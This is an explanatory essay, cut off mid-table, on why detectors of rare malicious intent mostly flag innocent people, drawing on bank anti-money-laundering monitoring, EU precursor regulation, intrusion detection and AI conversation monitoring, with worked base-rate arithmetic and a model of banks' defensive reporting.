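# Inferring malicious intent when bad actors are rare: lessons from bank monitoring and precursor sales for AI conversations

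## Why does an accurate detector mostly flag innocent people?

Detecting malicious intent means judging, from what people do or write, which of them are planning or concealing a crime. Banks try to do this from payments, sellers of certain chemicals from purchases, and AI companies from conversations. All three monitor very large numbers of people, almost all of them innocent, so a detector can classify nearly everyone correctly even though most of the people it flags are innocent. Statisticians call the failure to account for this the base-rate fallacy.

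Banks call this practice transaction monitoring. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects banks to know their clients and report suspicious behaviour, and national laws require them to do so. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, describes the usual process. Software compares payments with patterns that supposedly mark criminal activity and produces alerts. Bank investigators review the alerts and discard most of them. If suspicion remains, they send a suspicious activity report to the financial intelligence unit, a national agency that passes some of these reports to the police.

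Precursors are chemicals with lawful uses that can also be used to make explosives, other weapons or illegal drugs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars members of the public from buying certain explosives precursors above set concentrations, allows licences for a few of these chemicals, and requires sellers and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions.

AI companies came to this problem recently. OpenAI runs classifiers and other automated tools over what its users write, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained staff then read the flagged material in context, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It made more than 200 of these referrals in three months, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

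### Acts, objects and intentions

The difficulty of detection depends on what the detector has to find. Sometimes it is a forbidden act, such as a payment to a person under sanctions or the upload of a known image of child abuse. Checking against a list of names or of digital fingerprints of files can catch many of these acts without anyone having to infer intent. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks images of child abuse, alongside a classifier for the same material.

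A rule can also apply to a dangerous object. The European regulation ended licences for sodium chlorate and three related chemicals on the grounds that the general public has no legitimate use for them above the limit concentrations. A shop assistant can therefore refuse to sell one to a private customer without judging the customer's character. Purpose still matters, because professionals may buy these chemicals, and the regulation distinguishes a professional from a private buyer partly by what the person intends to do with the product.

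In other cases, the detector has to infer intent. The same regulation defines a suspicious transaction as one with reasonable grounds for suspecting that the substance "is intended for the illicit manufacture of explosives", and the duty to report applies at any concentration. Most conversations that worry an AI company also require inferring intent. A question about how a poison acts may come from a nurse, a novelist or a poisoner, and OpenAI concedes that automated systems can pick up signals of concern without fully capturing intent.

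Detecting money laundering is slightly different from inferring intent. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) points out that almost any dealing with criminal proceeds counts as laundering from a bank's point of view, whatever the client had in mind. The bank must instead infer where the money came from. But a list of payments doesn't show that, just as a list of questions doesn't show why someone asked them, so the statistical problem is the same.

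### A million accounts

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to people who mean harm. Its detector flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones, so it flags 9 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones.

| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 998,990 | about 998,991 |
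| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Five measures describe this situation, and they are easy to mix up:

- The base rate is the share of people, transactions or conversations that are truly malicious before anyone considers the evidence. Here it is 10 in a million, or 0.001%.
- Recall is the share of truly malicious cases that the detector flags: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags: about 1,000 of 999,990, or 0.1%.
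- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly malicious: 9 of about 1,009, or 0.9%.
- The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears in malicious cases than in innocent ones. For an alert from this detector it is 90% divided by 0.1%, which is 900.

Recall is the share of guilty people who are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people who are flagged. Each is calculated within one column of the table, so it requires knowing who is guilty. Precision is calculated within the top row, as the share of alerts that point to guilty people. It matches the position of a reviewer, who starts with the alerts and has to work out which people are guilty.

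Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, doesn't show whether a detector is useful when bad actors are rare. This detector is 99.9% accurate, but one that never flagged anyone would be 99.999% accurate. For this reason, Jensen and Iosifidis call accuracy a poor measure for bank monitoring.

The link between the measures is Bayes' rule. In words, the probability that a flagged account is malicious equals the share of all accounts that are both malicious and flagged, divided by the share of all accounts that are flagged for any reason. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

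$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times r}{b \times r + (1-b) \times f}$$

For the million accounts this is 0.000009 divided by the sum of 0.000009 and 0.00099999, which gives 0.0089, or about 0.9%.

The rule is easier to use in odds form, where the odds that a case is malicious after an alert equal the odds before the alert multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

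Before the alert, the odds that an account is guilty are 10 to 999,990, or 1 to 99,999. The alert multiplies those odds by 900, to roughly 1 to 111. That is strong evidence, and it narrows a million accounts to about a thousand, but guilt was so rare to begin with that a flagged account is still far more likely to be innocent. An alert like this justifies a closer look, which review in stages depends on, but it would be a terrible basis for an accusation.

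For at least half of its alerts to be right, the detector could flag no more than 9 of the 999,990 innocent accounts, the same as the number of malicious accounts it catches. That is a false positive rate of about 9 in a million, some 111 times lower than the original 0.1%, and it gives a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. Nearly all the room for improvement is in reducing false positives. Catching all 10 malicious accounts would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 8.3%.

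The odds form also explains why it matters what a detector looks for. Very few innocent people upload a known image of child abuse, so a match has an enormous likelihood ratio and can overcome a tiny base rate. A question about poisons is much weaker evidence of bad intent, because many innocent people ask about them.

### Axelsson's argument

The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson worked out what these systems would have to achieve to be useful. He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day it produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two attempted intrusions. Each attempt leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate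 is 2 in 100,000 records. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

He wanted at least half of the alarms to be real. He thought even this standard was lenient, because studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false.

With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect recall, 66% of the alarms are real. If recall drops to a more realistic 70%, 58% are still real. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises intrusions.

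In the 2% case, an officer could get through all the alarms. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day. De Carli's university lecture slides, *The Base-Rate Fallacy*, give this as one alarm every five minutes. Axelsson worried that after a few days of finding almost nothing, the officer would stop taking the alarms seriously and miss the two that mattered.

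Axelsson also compared his requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting the requirement, including the best entrant in an evaluation for the US military's research agency, though he doubted how far results from simulated traffic would carry over to real networks. The argument's inputs are its weakest part, because nobody had measured how many intrusions such a site suffers, and Axelsson admitted that his probabilities were "subjective at present". But the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. He estimated that intrusions would have to make up about 30% of activity before the problem went away, and a site with that many intrusions would have more serious problems than false alarms.

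### Detectors of AI misuse

Recent tests of AI security tools show the same drop in precision with measured error rates. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection, which means planting text that makes a language model obey an attacker. It reports that one detector, at the same threshold throughout, has a precision of 89% when one input in ten is an attack, 43% when it is one in a hundred, and 7% when it is one in a thousand. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 75. With that ratio and the base rate of the million accounts, fewer than one alert in a thousand would be right.

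The scores that researchers usually publish don't reflect this problem. A common one, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, which doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with a respectable 0.879 on this measure, where 1 is perfect. When 2% of cases were attacks, the detector gave 12 false alerts for each true one. When 0.1% were, only 0.4% of its alerts were real attacks. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) draws the same conclusion about the measure at a base rate of about one in a thousand. It also reports alerts per 10,000 transactions, which a supervisor can use to work out how many investigators to hire.

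Test sets also make detectors look better than they are, because attacks are far more common in them than in real life. In *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting fraudulent websites, 46% of the main test set is malicious, and the models do extremely well on it. All of them get worse as the benchmark's base rate of malicious sites falls from 5% towards 0.05%.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on who the innocent people are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* varied the harmless cases while keeping attacks at 2%. Precision was 11.7% with ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% with hard ones, which the detectors flagged more often. A detector tuned on small talk will look much better than it is, because a company that reads conversations would also see hard cases from crime writers, security researchers and frightened people describing a threat from someone else.

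When *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested general language models as misuse detectors, Mistral Large wrongly flagged 10.6% of harmless prompts, give or take 5.6 percentage points, which is far more than 9 in a million. At that rate, it would flag over 100,000 innocent people among the million accounts. The prompts came from a benchmark and the model is now old, so this result is weak evidence about the detectors companies use today. A small benchmark also couldn't show that a detector is good enough, because a tester would need more than 330,000 harmless cases without a single false alert to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 9 in a million.

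A false positive rate should also be reported with its unit, because a rate per conversation can be much lower than the rate per account. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of innocent conversations. If its errors are independent, about 9.5% of innocent users who hold 100 conversations will be flagged at least once. The errors are probably not independent, since the same crime writer will trigger the detector repeatedly. False alerts would then fall on fewer innocent users, but each of those users would be flagged more often.

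### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

People who work against money laundering often say that their systems have a false positive rate of 95%. They nearly always mean that 95% of alerts turn out to be wrong (the next section examines how often that is true). That would make precision 5%, with 19 false alerts for each true one. A false positive rate of 95% would instead mean that the system flags 95% of all innocent customers, or about 950,000 people among the million account holders. With a recall of 90%, such a detector would flag innocent customers at a higher rate than guilty ones, so an alert would be weak evidence of innocence.

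The detector in the example has a false positive rate of 0.1%, yet 99% of its alerts are wrong. Converting one number to the other requires the base rate. For example, if a system has 90% recall and 95% of its alerts are wrong, its false positive rate is about 1.7% when one customer in a thousand is malicious, and about 0.017% when one in 100,000 is.

Some software vendors and researchers use "false-positive rate" loosely, to mean the share of alerts that are wrong. Unit21's *Transaction Monitoring*, a software vendor's page, calls nine wrong alerts out of ten a 90% false-positive rate. Redhead also defines the "False Positive (FP) Rate" as a proportion of alerts, and describes it as one of the two measures that the industry cites most. A technical paper, *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), cites "false positives rates around 95–98%" in the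 same sense. The proper statistical term for the share of flagged cases that are wrong is the false discovery rate, which *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) uses.

Even specialists in the fallacy sometimes mix up the probabilities. Axelsson defines the false alarm rate correctly, but a page later uses the term for the share of alarms that are false, in an example where 50 of 100 are. De Carli sets a puzzle about an airport scanner that is "90% accurate" and writes this down as a 90% probability that a person who sets it off is a terrorist. That is the probability the puzzle asks for, and De Carli then correctly calculates it as 0.3%.

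The confusion can lead a bank to overpay for a detection tool. Redhead reports from interviews that machine learning might reduce "FP rates" by 40–50%. Suppose that 95 of every 100 alerts are wrong and a new tool halves "the false positive rate". If that means the tool removes half of the false alerts and keeps the true ones, about 90% of the remaining alerts are still wrong. If it means the tool halves the share of alerts that are wrong, more than half of the remaining alerts are right.

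### The base rate is usually a guess

All of these calculations need a base rate, which hardly anyone has in practice. A victim of card fraud calls the bank, so the bank learns what it missed. But money laundering has no direct victim, as Jensen and Iosifidis observe, and the authorities tell banks little about what became of their reports. One dataset in Jensen and Iosifidis's review covers about 330,000 bank clients, of whom about 0.004% had been reported for laundering. That figure is not a base rate, because a report records only a suspicion, launderers the bank never noticed count as innocent, and the dataset includes only a sample of the clients who weren't reported.

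AI companies are in no better position. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for its 200-odd referrals. We can't calculate a precision or a base rate from that figure without knowing how many alerts led to the referrals and how many of the users involved meant harm. Later events may not show whether a user meant harm. If the company bans a user and nothing happens, the user may have been harmless, or the ban may have prevented harm.

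Thoroughly investigating a random sample of accounts, the obvious remedy, is far too expensive when offences are rare. If one account in 100,000 is malicious, a random sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no malicious accounts. Even if the sample did contain one, investigators would still have to recognise it.

What remains is to try several values. This is what the same detector, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, does to the million accounts when the base rate is ten times lower or higher:

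| Base rate | Malicious accounts | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | False positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.9 on average | about 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 9 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% | 90 in a million |

The number of false alerts barely changes, because nearly everybody is innocent in every row. Precision therefore rises and falls almost in step with the base rate. For this reason, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which proposes ways to test defences against AI impersonation, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. One defence in its worked example has these same two error rates and reaches 47.4% precision at a base rate of one in a thousand. So two people can agree on a detector's error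 rates but expect very different results from it because they have made different guesses about how many bad actors there are. One may expect about half of the alerts to be real, while the other expects one in a thousand.

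## How often are banks' alerts right?

Banks can't count how many of their alerts point to real launderers, only how many lead to a report. In most published figures that share is between 2% and 10%, and the police can immediately use perhaps one report in ten. These figures show how many suspicions pass each round of review, not how many are correct.

### From payment to investigator

Suppose a café in the United States deposits $9,000 in cash on each of three days and then sends most of the money abroad. Banks there must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so the owner may be keeping deposits small to avoid a report. Or the café may be busy and have a foreign supplier.

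Software first decides whether to raise an alert, based on amounts, dates, types of payment, countries and a few facts about the client. The café might trigger a rule about several cash deposits just under the limit within a week. Banks write these rules with little guidance from the police, and a specialist told Redhead that the job can feel like "a shot in the dark".

An analyst then decides whether the alert deserves more time. Analysts at this level are often recent graduates in another country, according to Redhead, and they have little information beyond the bank's file on the client and what they can find online. They may see that the café deposits similar amounts every summer and close the alert. A second team checks the remaining alerts for grounds for concern, and may ask the client or another bank for information. The most experienced investigators handle the last stage, with more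 time and more data, though less than the police have. Privacy laws often stop them from seeing what the client does at other banks. They can close the case, send the client for a general review or recommend a report.

Banks can also combine several alerts into one case before deciding whether to report it. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) describes this process at DNB, Norway's largest bank. Staff put alerts through a simple first check and group those that pass into cases, each built around one main suspect. Experienced inspectors then decide which cases to report.

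The legal test for a report is suspicion. According to the *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US financial intelligence unit, a bank must report dealings of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they may involve illegal activity. It must also report them if they have no apparent lawful purpose and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation for them. The café's bank could therefore properly report an innocent owner.

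American reports go into a database, where many are not looked at until an investigator searches for a name. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records more than 63.9 million searches of its data in the year to September 2025. An investigator who finds the café's report can compare it with police records and decide whether to open a case or add to an existing one. Only a court can decide whether the owner is guilty, if the case gets that far.

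### What happens to 1,000 alerts

Redhead collected figures from consultancies' surveys and 63 interviews between March and August 2020. Banks discarded about 70–95% of alerts and turned 2–10% into reports. These ranges don't account for all alerts, partly because some lead to a review of the client but no report.

Evidence on how useful the reports are to police is more limited. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which found that only 10% of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value. In interviews for a 2019 study, former senior police officials put the share at 1–2%. Redhead calls most such figures guesses, because agencies don't usually trace what happens to a report.

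The best counts come from the United States. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large American banks in 2018. In the previous year they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports, or about 4 for every 100 alerts. If anything, the share of alerts that led to a report was lower, because banks also file reports after tip-offs from their own staff. Some banks also recorded inquiries from law enforcement, and at the median bank 4% of reports led to one. The institute represents banks and was arguing that the rules were out of date, but these numbers come from records.

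Jullum and colleagues had 2,557 alerts from the bank DNB for the second half of 2016, of which 371 became cases and 147 became reports. Because they had removed overlapping alerts so that each case contributed only one, the bank's raw rates would differ.

For 1,000 alerts, the figures work out like this:

| Figures used | Reports | Reports of early use to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Redhead's ranges, with Europol's 10% | 20–100 | 2–10 |
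| Redhead's ranges, with the former officials' 1–2% | 20–100 | 0.2–2 |
| Bank Policy Institute, 19 US banks, 2017 | 40 | 1.6 (follow-up inquiries) |
| Jullum and colleagues, DNB, late 2016 | 57 | not measured |

On any of these figures, at least 990 of the 1,000 alerts produce nothing that the police can use straight away.

The share of alerts that lead to reports varies widely between kinds of banking. Redhead quotes a survey by the consultancy EY (2018) in which 14% of alerts in retail banking led to reports, against 5% for corporate clients, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. The survey also found that these rates had not improved since 2014. A few of Redhead's interviewees reported much better results, and one head of monitoring at a European institution attributed a rate above 30% to regular tuning of the rules.

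Referrals from bank employees lead to reports more often than software alerts do. According to Redhead's interviewees, 50–60% of referrals from front-office staff lead to reports. But staff refer only customers they already find suspicious, while the software has to judge every payment. The Bank Policy Institute's survey suggests that a bank's rating of a customer as high-risk is a much weaker signal. The surveyed banks had given about 2.36 million customers this rating. At the median bank, about 6% of these customers were the subject of a report and 0.3% of a police inquiry.

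Most of these figures are six to ten years old. Official statistics don't replace them because they count reports, not alerts. FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. *More SARs, not better ones* (Butler, 2026) gives just over 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, but includes only original reports. Corrections and follow-up reports on continuing activity add about 20%, which may explain most of the difference.

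### Why none of these figures is precision

When a bank says 95% of its alerts are wrong, it means its staff dismissed 95% of them. The staff may have dismissed some real launderers, and some of the people they reported are innocent. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, could therefore be higher or lower than the 5% that staff reported, and nobody can tell which from the bank's records.

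The police response to a report doesn't settle whether the report was right either. The police may follow up on a report about an innocent person, or ignore a good one because they are short of staff or have other priorities. A report may also become useful only years later, when the client's name comes up in another case. Banks seldom learn what the police did with their reports.

The number of reports can also overstate the number of people reported, because several reports may concern the same person. Norwegian banks don't tell clients about the reports, so a client may carry on as before and be reported again. Butler estimates that about 15% of all US filings are follow-ups on activity already reported.

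Law enforcement statistics make the system look far more successful, but they don't measure how often reports are right. FinCEN says that the main subject appeared in at least one report from a bank or other business in 88.6% of the cases that the US tax agency's criminal investigators opened in fiscal year 2025. This figure includes routine reports of large cash transactions. More importantly, it is the share of investigated subjects who appeared in reports, so it resembles recall and could be high simply because banks report so many people. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with such a report. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), from the US Government Accountability Office, found that more than 72% of staff at six federal agencies had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. That is a share of investigators, so it would be the same whether they had used most of the reports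 or hardly any.

A ratio can also be misleadingly low. Global Economics Group's *Are we winning the war on financial crime?* compares the 4.6 million suspicious activity reports of fiscal year 2023 with 11,367 subjects of FBI cases who appeared in such reports, and concludes that 0.25% of reports end up in an FBI case. But the 11,367 are people, and the same table in FinCEN's review links them to 21,927 reports, which would make the share 0.48%.

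Even the corrected figure covers only five programmes at one agency in one year, although 472 agencies had access to the reports. The Global Economics Group also divides $61 billion of compliance costs by the number of FBI subjects and gets about $5 million per case. The $61 billion covers Canada as well as the United States, so the calculation counts Canadian banks' spending as part of the cost of FBI cases.

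The same calculation for fiscal year 2025 gives 8,318 people and 20,132 reports. The share based on people drops from 0.25% to 0.17%, while the share based on reports drops only from 0.48% to 0.42%. More than half of the fall in the number of people came from a single programme against organised drug crime, so the ratio depends heavily on which cases the FBI is working on, and neither drop means that banks' suspicions became less accurate.

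### What machine learning changed

Banks often use machine learning to sort the alerts their rules produce. A model scores each alert based on how past alerts turned out, and investigators either review the highest-scoring alerts first or never see the lowest-scoring ones. A specialist at a software vendor told Redhead that handling an alert typically accounts for over 90% of its cost, so good sorting could save a lot of money.

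Jullum and colleagues ran the most informative public test, on DNB's data. They trained a model on transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on the next six months. The model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It uses data about the payment itself and, for both sender and receiver, background facts, two months of transactions and the outcomes of earlier alerts. The test set contained the 2,557 alerts and 2,410 randomly chosen transactions that had caused no alert.

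To find 95% of the transactions that DNB had reported, investigators following the model's ranking would need 36% fewer reviews than under the bank's existing system. To find 80%, they would need 51% fewer. In numbers of reviews:

| Share of reported transactions found | Reviews, existing system | Reviews, model's ranking | Reports found | Model's reviews that end in a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
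| 95% | about 2,430 | about 1,560 | 140 | 9% |
| 80% | about 2,050 | about 1,010 | 118 | 12% |

Under the existing system, just under 6% of reviews ended in a report. The model can halve the review work, but nearly nine in ten reviews would still end without a report, and the bank would miss 29 transactions that it had reported. The bank would also have to choose a cut-off in advance, without knowing exactly how many reports it would lose.

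This is good evidence for using a model to rank existing alerts, but much weaker evidence for letting one scan every payment. Jullum and colleagues expect slightly better results in real use, because ordinary transactions are easy to recognise. But their test set had about one ordinary transaction per alert, while a typical bank handles millions of transactions a day. At that scale, even a 0.1% false positive rate would create thousands of extra reviews daily.

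The study also shows that dismissed alerts are useful training data. Without them, the model was much worse at telling reported alerts from the rest. Its area under the ROC curve on alerts fell from 0.82 to 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Jullum and colleagues suspect that researchers often leave dismissed alerts out because banks don't store them.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has tested more ambitious systems on artificial data. *Project Aurora* (2025), from its research arm, the Innovation Hub, describes a simulation, completed in 2023, in which banks pooled their data while protecting clients' privacy. The pooled systems detected up to three times as much complex laundering as separate banks using rules, with up to 80% fewer false positives. The simulation covered 29 institutions in six countries and more than 155,000 accounts, according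 to the Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*.

If 95 of every 100 alerts had been wrong, these two best-case gains together would leave 19 wrong alerts and 15 right ones, raising the share that are right from 5% to about 44%. However, the simulation changed the models and the available data together, so it doesn't show how much a single bank would gain by replacing its rules with machine learning.

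*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, separated these effects better. It simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with 308 million transactions over a year and 2,000 laundering schemes. About 1% of the accounts were illicit, and each model flagged the 1% it rated riskiest. There were therefore about as many flags as illicit accounts, which made recall and precision about equal to each other.

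Banks working alone with a modern model found 44% of the illicit accounts. With risk scores from the payment system, which records transfers between banks, they found 49%. They did better on kinds of scheme that were in the training data (57%) than on new ones (41%), which matters because launderers change their methods. When models looked for unusual behaviour without any past examples, 92–95% of their flags were wrong.

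Hertha's designers could also make flags more accurate by letting the model miss more illicit accounts. When the payment system's model flagged only the riskiest 0.2% of accounts, 95% of its flags were right, but it found only about a fifth of the illicit accounts. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, only 27% of its flags were right.

A precision of 44% is far higher than any that banks report, but much of the difference could come from the base rate. If only one account in a thousand were illicit and the model's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 7%. The Innovation Hub considers a base rate of 1% realistic, based on expert opinion and existing statistics, but nobody has measured the true rate. Because researchers planted the crimes in the simulation, they can calculate recall exactly, but only for the kinds of laundering that experts already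 know about.

### Training on past reports

Models trained on real data need confirmed cases of money laundering, which banks don't have, so researchers usually use past reports instead. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* counts an alert as a true positive if the analyst found it suspicious. Jullum and colleagues take a similar approach, arguing that a bank's legal task is to report suspicious transactions, whatever a court later decides. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) makes the same point about international standards.

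That defence works if the aim is to comply with the law at lower cost, but not if it is to catch launderers. Suppose a bank has 100 launderers among its clients. Its rules produce alerts on 40 of them, and investigators report 30 of those. A new model that finds 29 of the 30 will seem to have a recall of 97%, but it has found only 29% of the launderers. If it also flags some of the 60 whom the rules missed, the test will count those correct flags as errors, because the records list these people as ordinary clients.

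Training can also make old suspicions persist. The DNB model's inputs include the shares of a person's past transactions that led to alerts, cases and reports. This is sensible, since someone who has behaved suspiciously before may do so again. But a mistaken report can also raise the person's score and make another report more likely.

*A Synthetic Data Set to Benchmark AML Methods* (2024) provides 20,000 artificial alerts modelled on data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. Researchers can use it to compare methods fairly, but public test data built from alerts contains no information about money launderers who never triggered one.

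The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, criticises the "no SAR left behind" expectation in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*. Under this expectation, a new system must catch everything that led to a suspicious activity report (SAR) under the old one. The group argues that losing some past cases may be worthwhile if the new system finds more valuable ones. It also recommends training models on other evidence, such as cases that staff raised themselves and police orders to hand over records. These examples don't depend on the old rules, but they are still a biased sample because they cover only people whom an employee or a police officer had noticed.

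### Looking below the threshold

Banks have one routine way to look for what their rules miss, called below-the-line testing. Suppose a rule produces an alert when a client deposits more than $20,000 in cash in a month. The bank samples clients who deposited between $18,000 and $20,000, and investigators review them as if they had caused alerts. If many of these reviews lead to reports, the threshold is too high. Above-the-line testing checks whether the threshold is too low. If alerts for deposits between $20,000 and $22,000 almost never lead to reports, the bank can consider raising the threshold.

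The test matters because a bank can easily improve its reporting rate by raising thresholds until only the most obvious cases trigger alerts. It would then waste fewer reviews but miss more crime. According to Redhead, FinCEN has fined American banks for limiting alerts to the number their investigators could handle.

Sampling just below a threshold takes less work than sampling all clients, because suspicious behaviour is probably more common there. But if investigators review 300 clients and find nothing to report, the bank can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the clients in that range deserve a report. A range of 50,000 clients could still contain up to about 500 who do.

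The sample also leaves out launderers whose behaviour is nowhere near the threshold. Someone who moves money through many small online transfers will never appear in a sample of large cash deposits. The Wolfsberg Group complains that banks typically lower an existing threshold only slightly, by 10% for example, which is unlikely to improve detection much. It suggests using these reviews to test entirely different models, which would flag some people the current rules miss.

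Banks can also test their software against cases they learned about in other ways. When an employee's referral leads to a report, the bank can check whether its software had flagged the same client, and if not, why. Police requests to search for a suspect's accounts or transactions allow a similar check, because a bank that finds a match can see whether its monitoring had flagged the person before the police asked. In fiscal year 2025, US financial institutions received 1,065 such requests through FinCEN, covering 6,883 people suspected of terrorism or money laundering, and reported 64,259 matches.

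## Why do banks report so much, and does it help the police?

American regulators fine banks for failing to report suspicious customers, but not for reporting innocent ones, so a bank that is unsure is safer filing a report. Reporting weak suspicions mainly to avoid blame or penalties is called defensive reporting. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows how defensive reporting can make reports less useful to the police even when banks are honest. Evidence from the United States, Italy and the Netherlands supports only part of this argument. The argument is also weaker for police who search old reports than for police who need new ones to find suspects.

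### What a bank risks by not reporting

A compliance officer at the bank sees that the café owner has deposited $9,000 in cash on each of three days, and thinks the owner is probably innocent. Takáts cites a FinCEN estimate that filing a report takes between half an hour and three hours. If the officer files one and the owner is innocent, nothing further happens to the bank. But if the officer closes the case without filing a report and the police later arrest the owner for laundering drug money, regulators will ask why the bank didn't report the deposits.

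Several features of American law encourage the officer to file. The duty to report depends on suspicion, and according to Takáts, the authorities deliberately left that term vague so that launderers couldn't learn exactly what to avoid. The vagueness also means that banks can't tell when they have reported enough. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) explains that customers can't sue a bank for reporting them. This immunity is there for a good reason, since banks might otherwise be afraid to report anyone, but it also means that a bank risks very little by filing a careless report.

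Regulators can fine banks heavily for failing to report. In the mid-2000s, they fined Arab Bank $24 million, Riggs Bank $25 million and AmSouth Bank $50 million. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on such reporting. It was FinCEN's largest such penalty against a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

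Formally, regulators punish banks for poor procedures, not for individual missed reports. But Takáts argues that they judge those procedures by whether the bank reported the transactions that look suspicious in hindsight. The "no SAR left behind" expectation, which the Wolfsberg Group criticises, adds to the pressure to report.

Banks have some reasons to limit their reporting. Reports take staff time, and a bank known for reporting good customers may lose them. But these costs are small compared with a fine of tens of millions of dollars.

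### Takáts's model

Takáts models the bank as an informant that the government must motivate. The model follows a single transaction through five steps:

1. The transaction is either laundering or legitimate, and legitimate is more likely.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it sees a signal that the transaction is suspicious or not. The signal is right more often than wrong, but never certain.
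3. The bank decides whether to report. Each report costs it something, and a report can't convey how strong the suspicion is.
4. The government sees only whether the bank reported. It decides how hard to investigate, and more effort gives it a better chance of learning the truth.
5. If the government proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, it fines the bank.

At the third step, the bank compares the cost of a report with the fine it can expect if it doesn't file one. It reports when

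$$c < q \times I_0 \times F$$

Here *c* is the cost of a report, *q* is the probability of laundering given the signal, *I*₀ is the probability that the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, and *F* is the fine.

If the fine is very low, monitoring costs the bank more than it saves, so the bank does nothing. A higher fine makes monitoring worthwhile. The bank then reports only transactions that look suspicious, because *q* is much higher for them, and the government catches more launderers by concentrating on the reports. But if the fine keeps rising, not reporting becomes too risky even when *q* is tiny, so the bank reports everything.

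At that point the reports are worthless. If the bank reports every transaction, the probability that a reported one is laundering is the base rate, so the government has no reason to investigate one before another. If the bank reported nothing, the government would know just as much and the bank would save the cost of monitoring and paperwork. Takáts therefore concludes that very high fines are worse for society than no fines.

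### An example with 1,000 customers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from Takáts. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers, 20 of whom are launderers. Monitoring costs $20 per customer, and each report costs $100. The bank's monitoring has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, so 212 customers look suspicious, of whom 16 are launderers. The police can investigate 100 customers, and an investigation always reveals whether a customer is a launderer.

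In Takáts's model, the government divides its effort in proportion to the probability of guilt. If the bank reports the 212 suspicious customers, the police spend 80 investigations on them and 20 on the other 788. Those 20 investigations find almost nobody guilty, but without them the bank would never be fined and would have no reason to report.

| Fine per missed launderer | What the bank does | Customers reported | Launderers found, on average |
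|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $26,000 | Doesn't monitor | 0 | 2 |
| About $101,000 to $776,000 | Reports suspicious customers | 212 | 6.1 |
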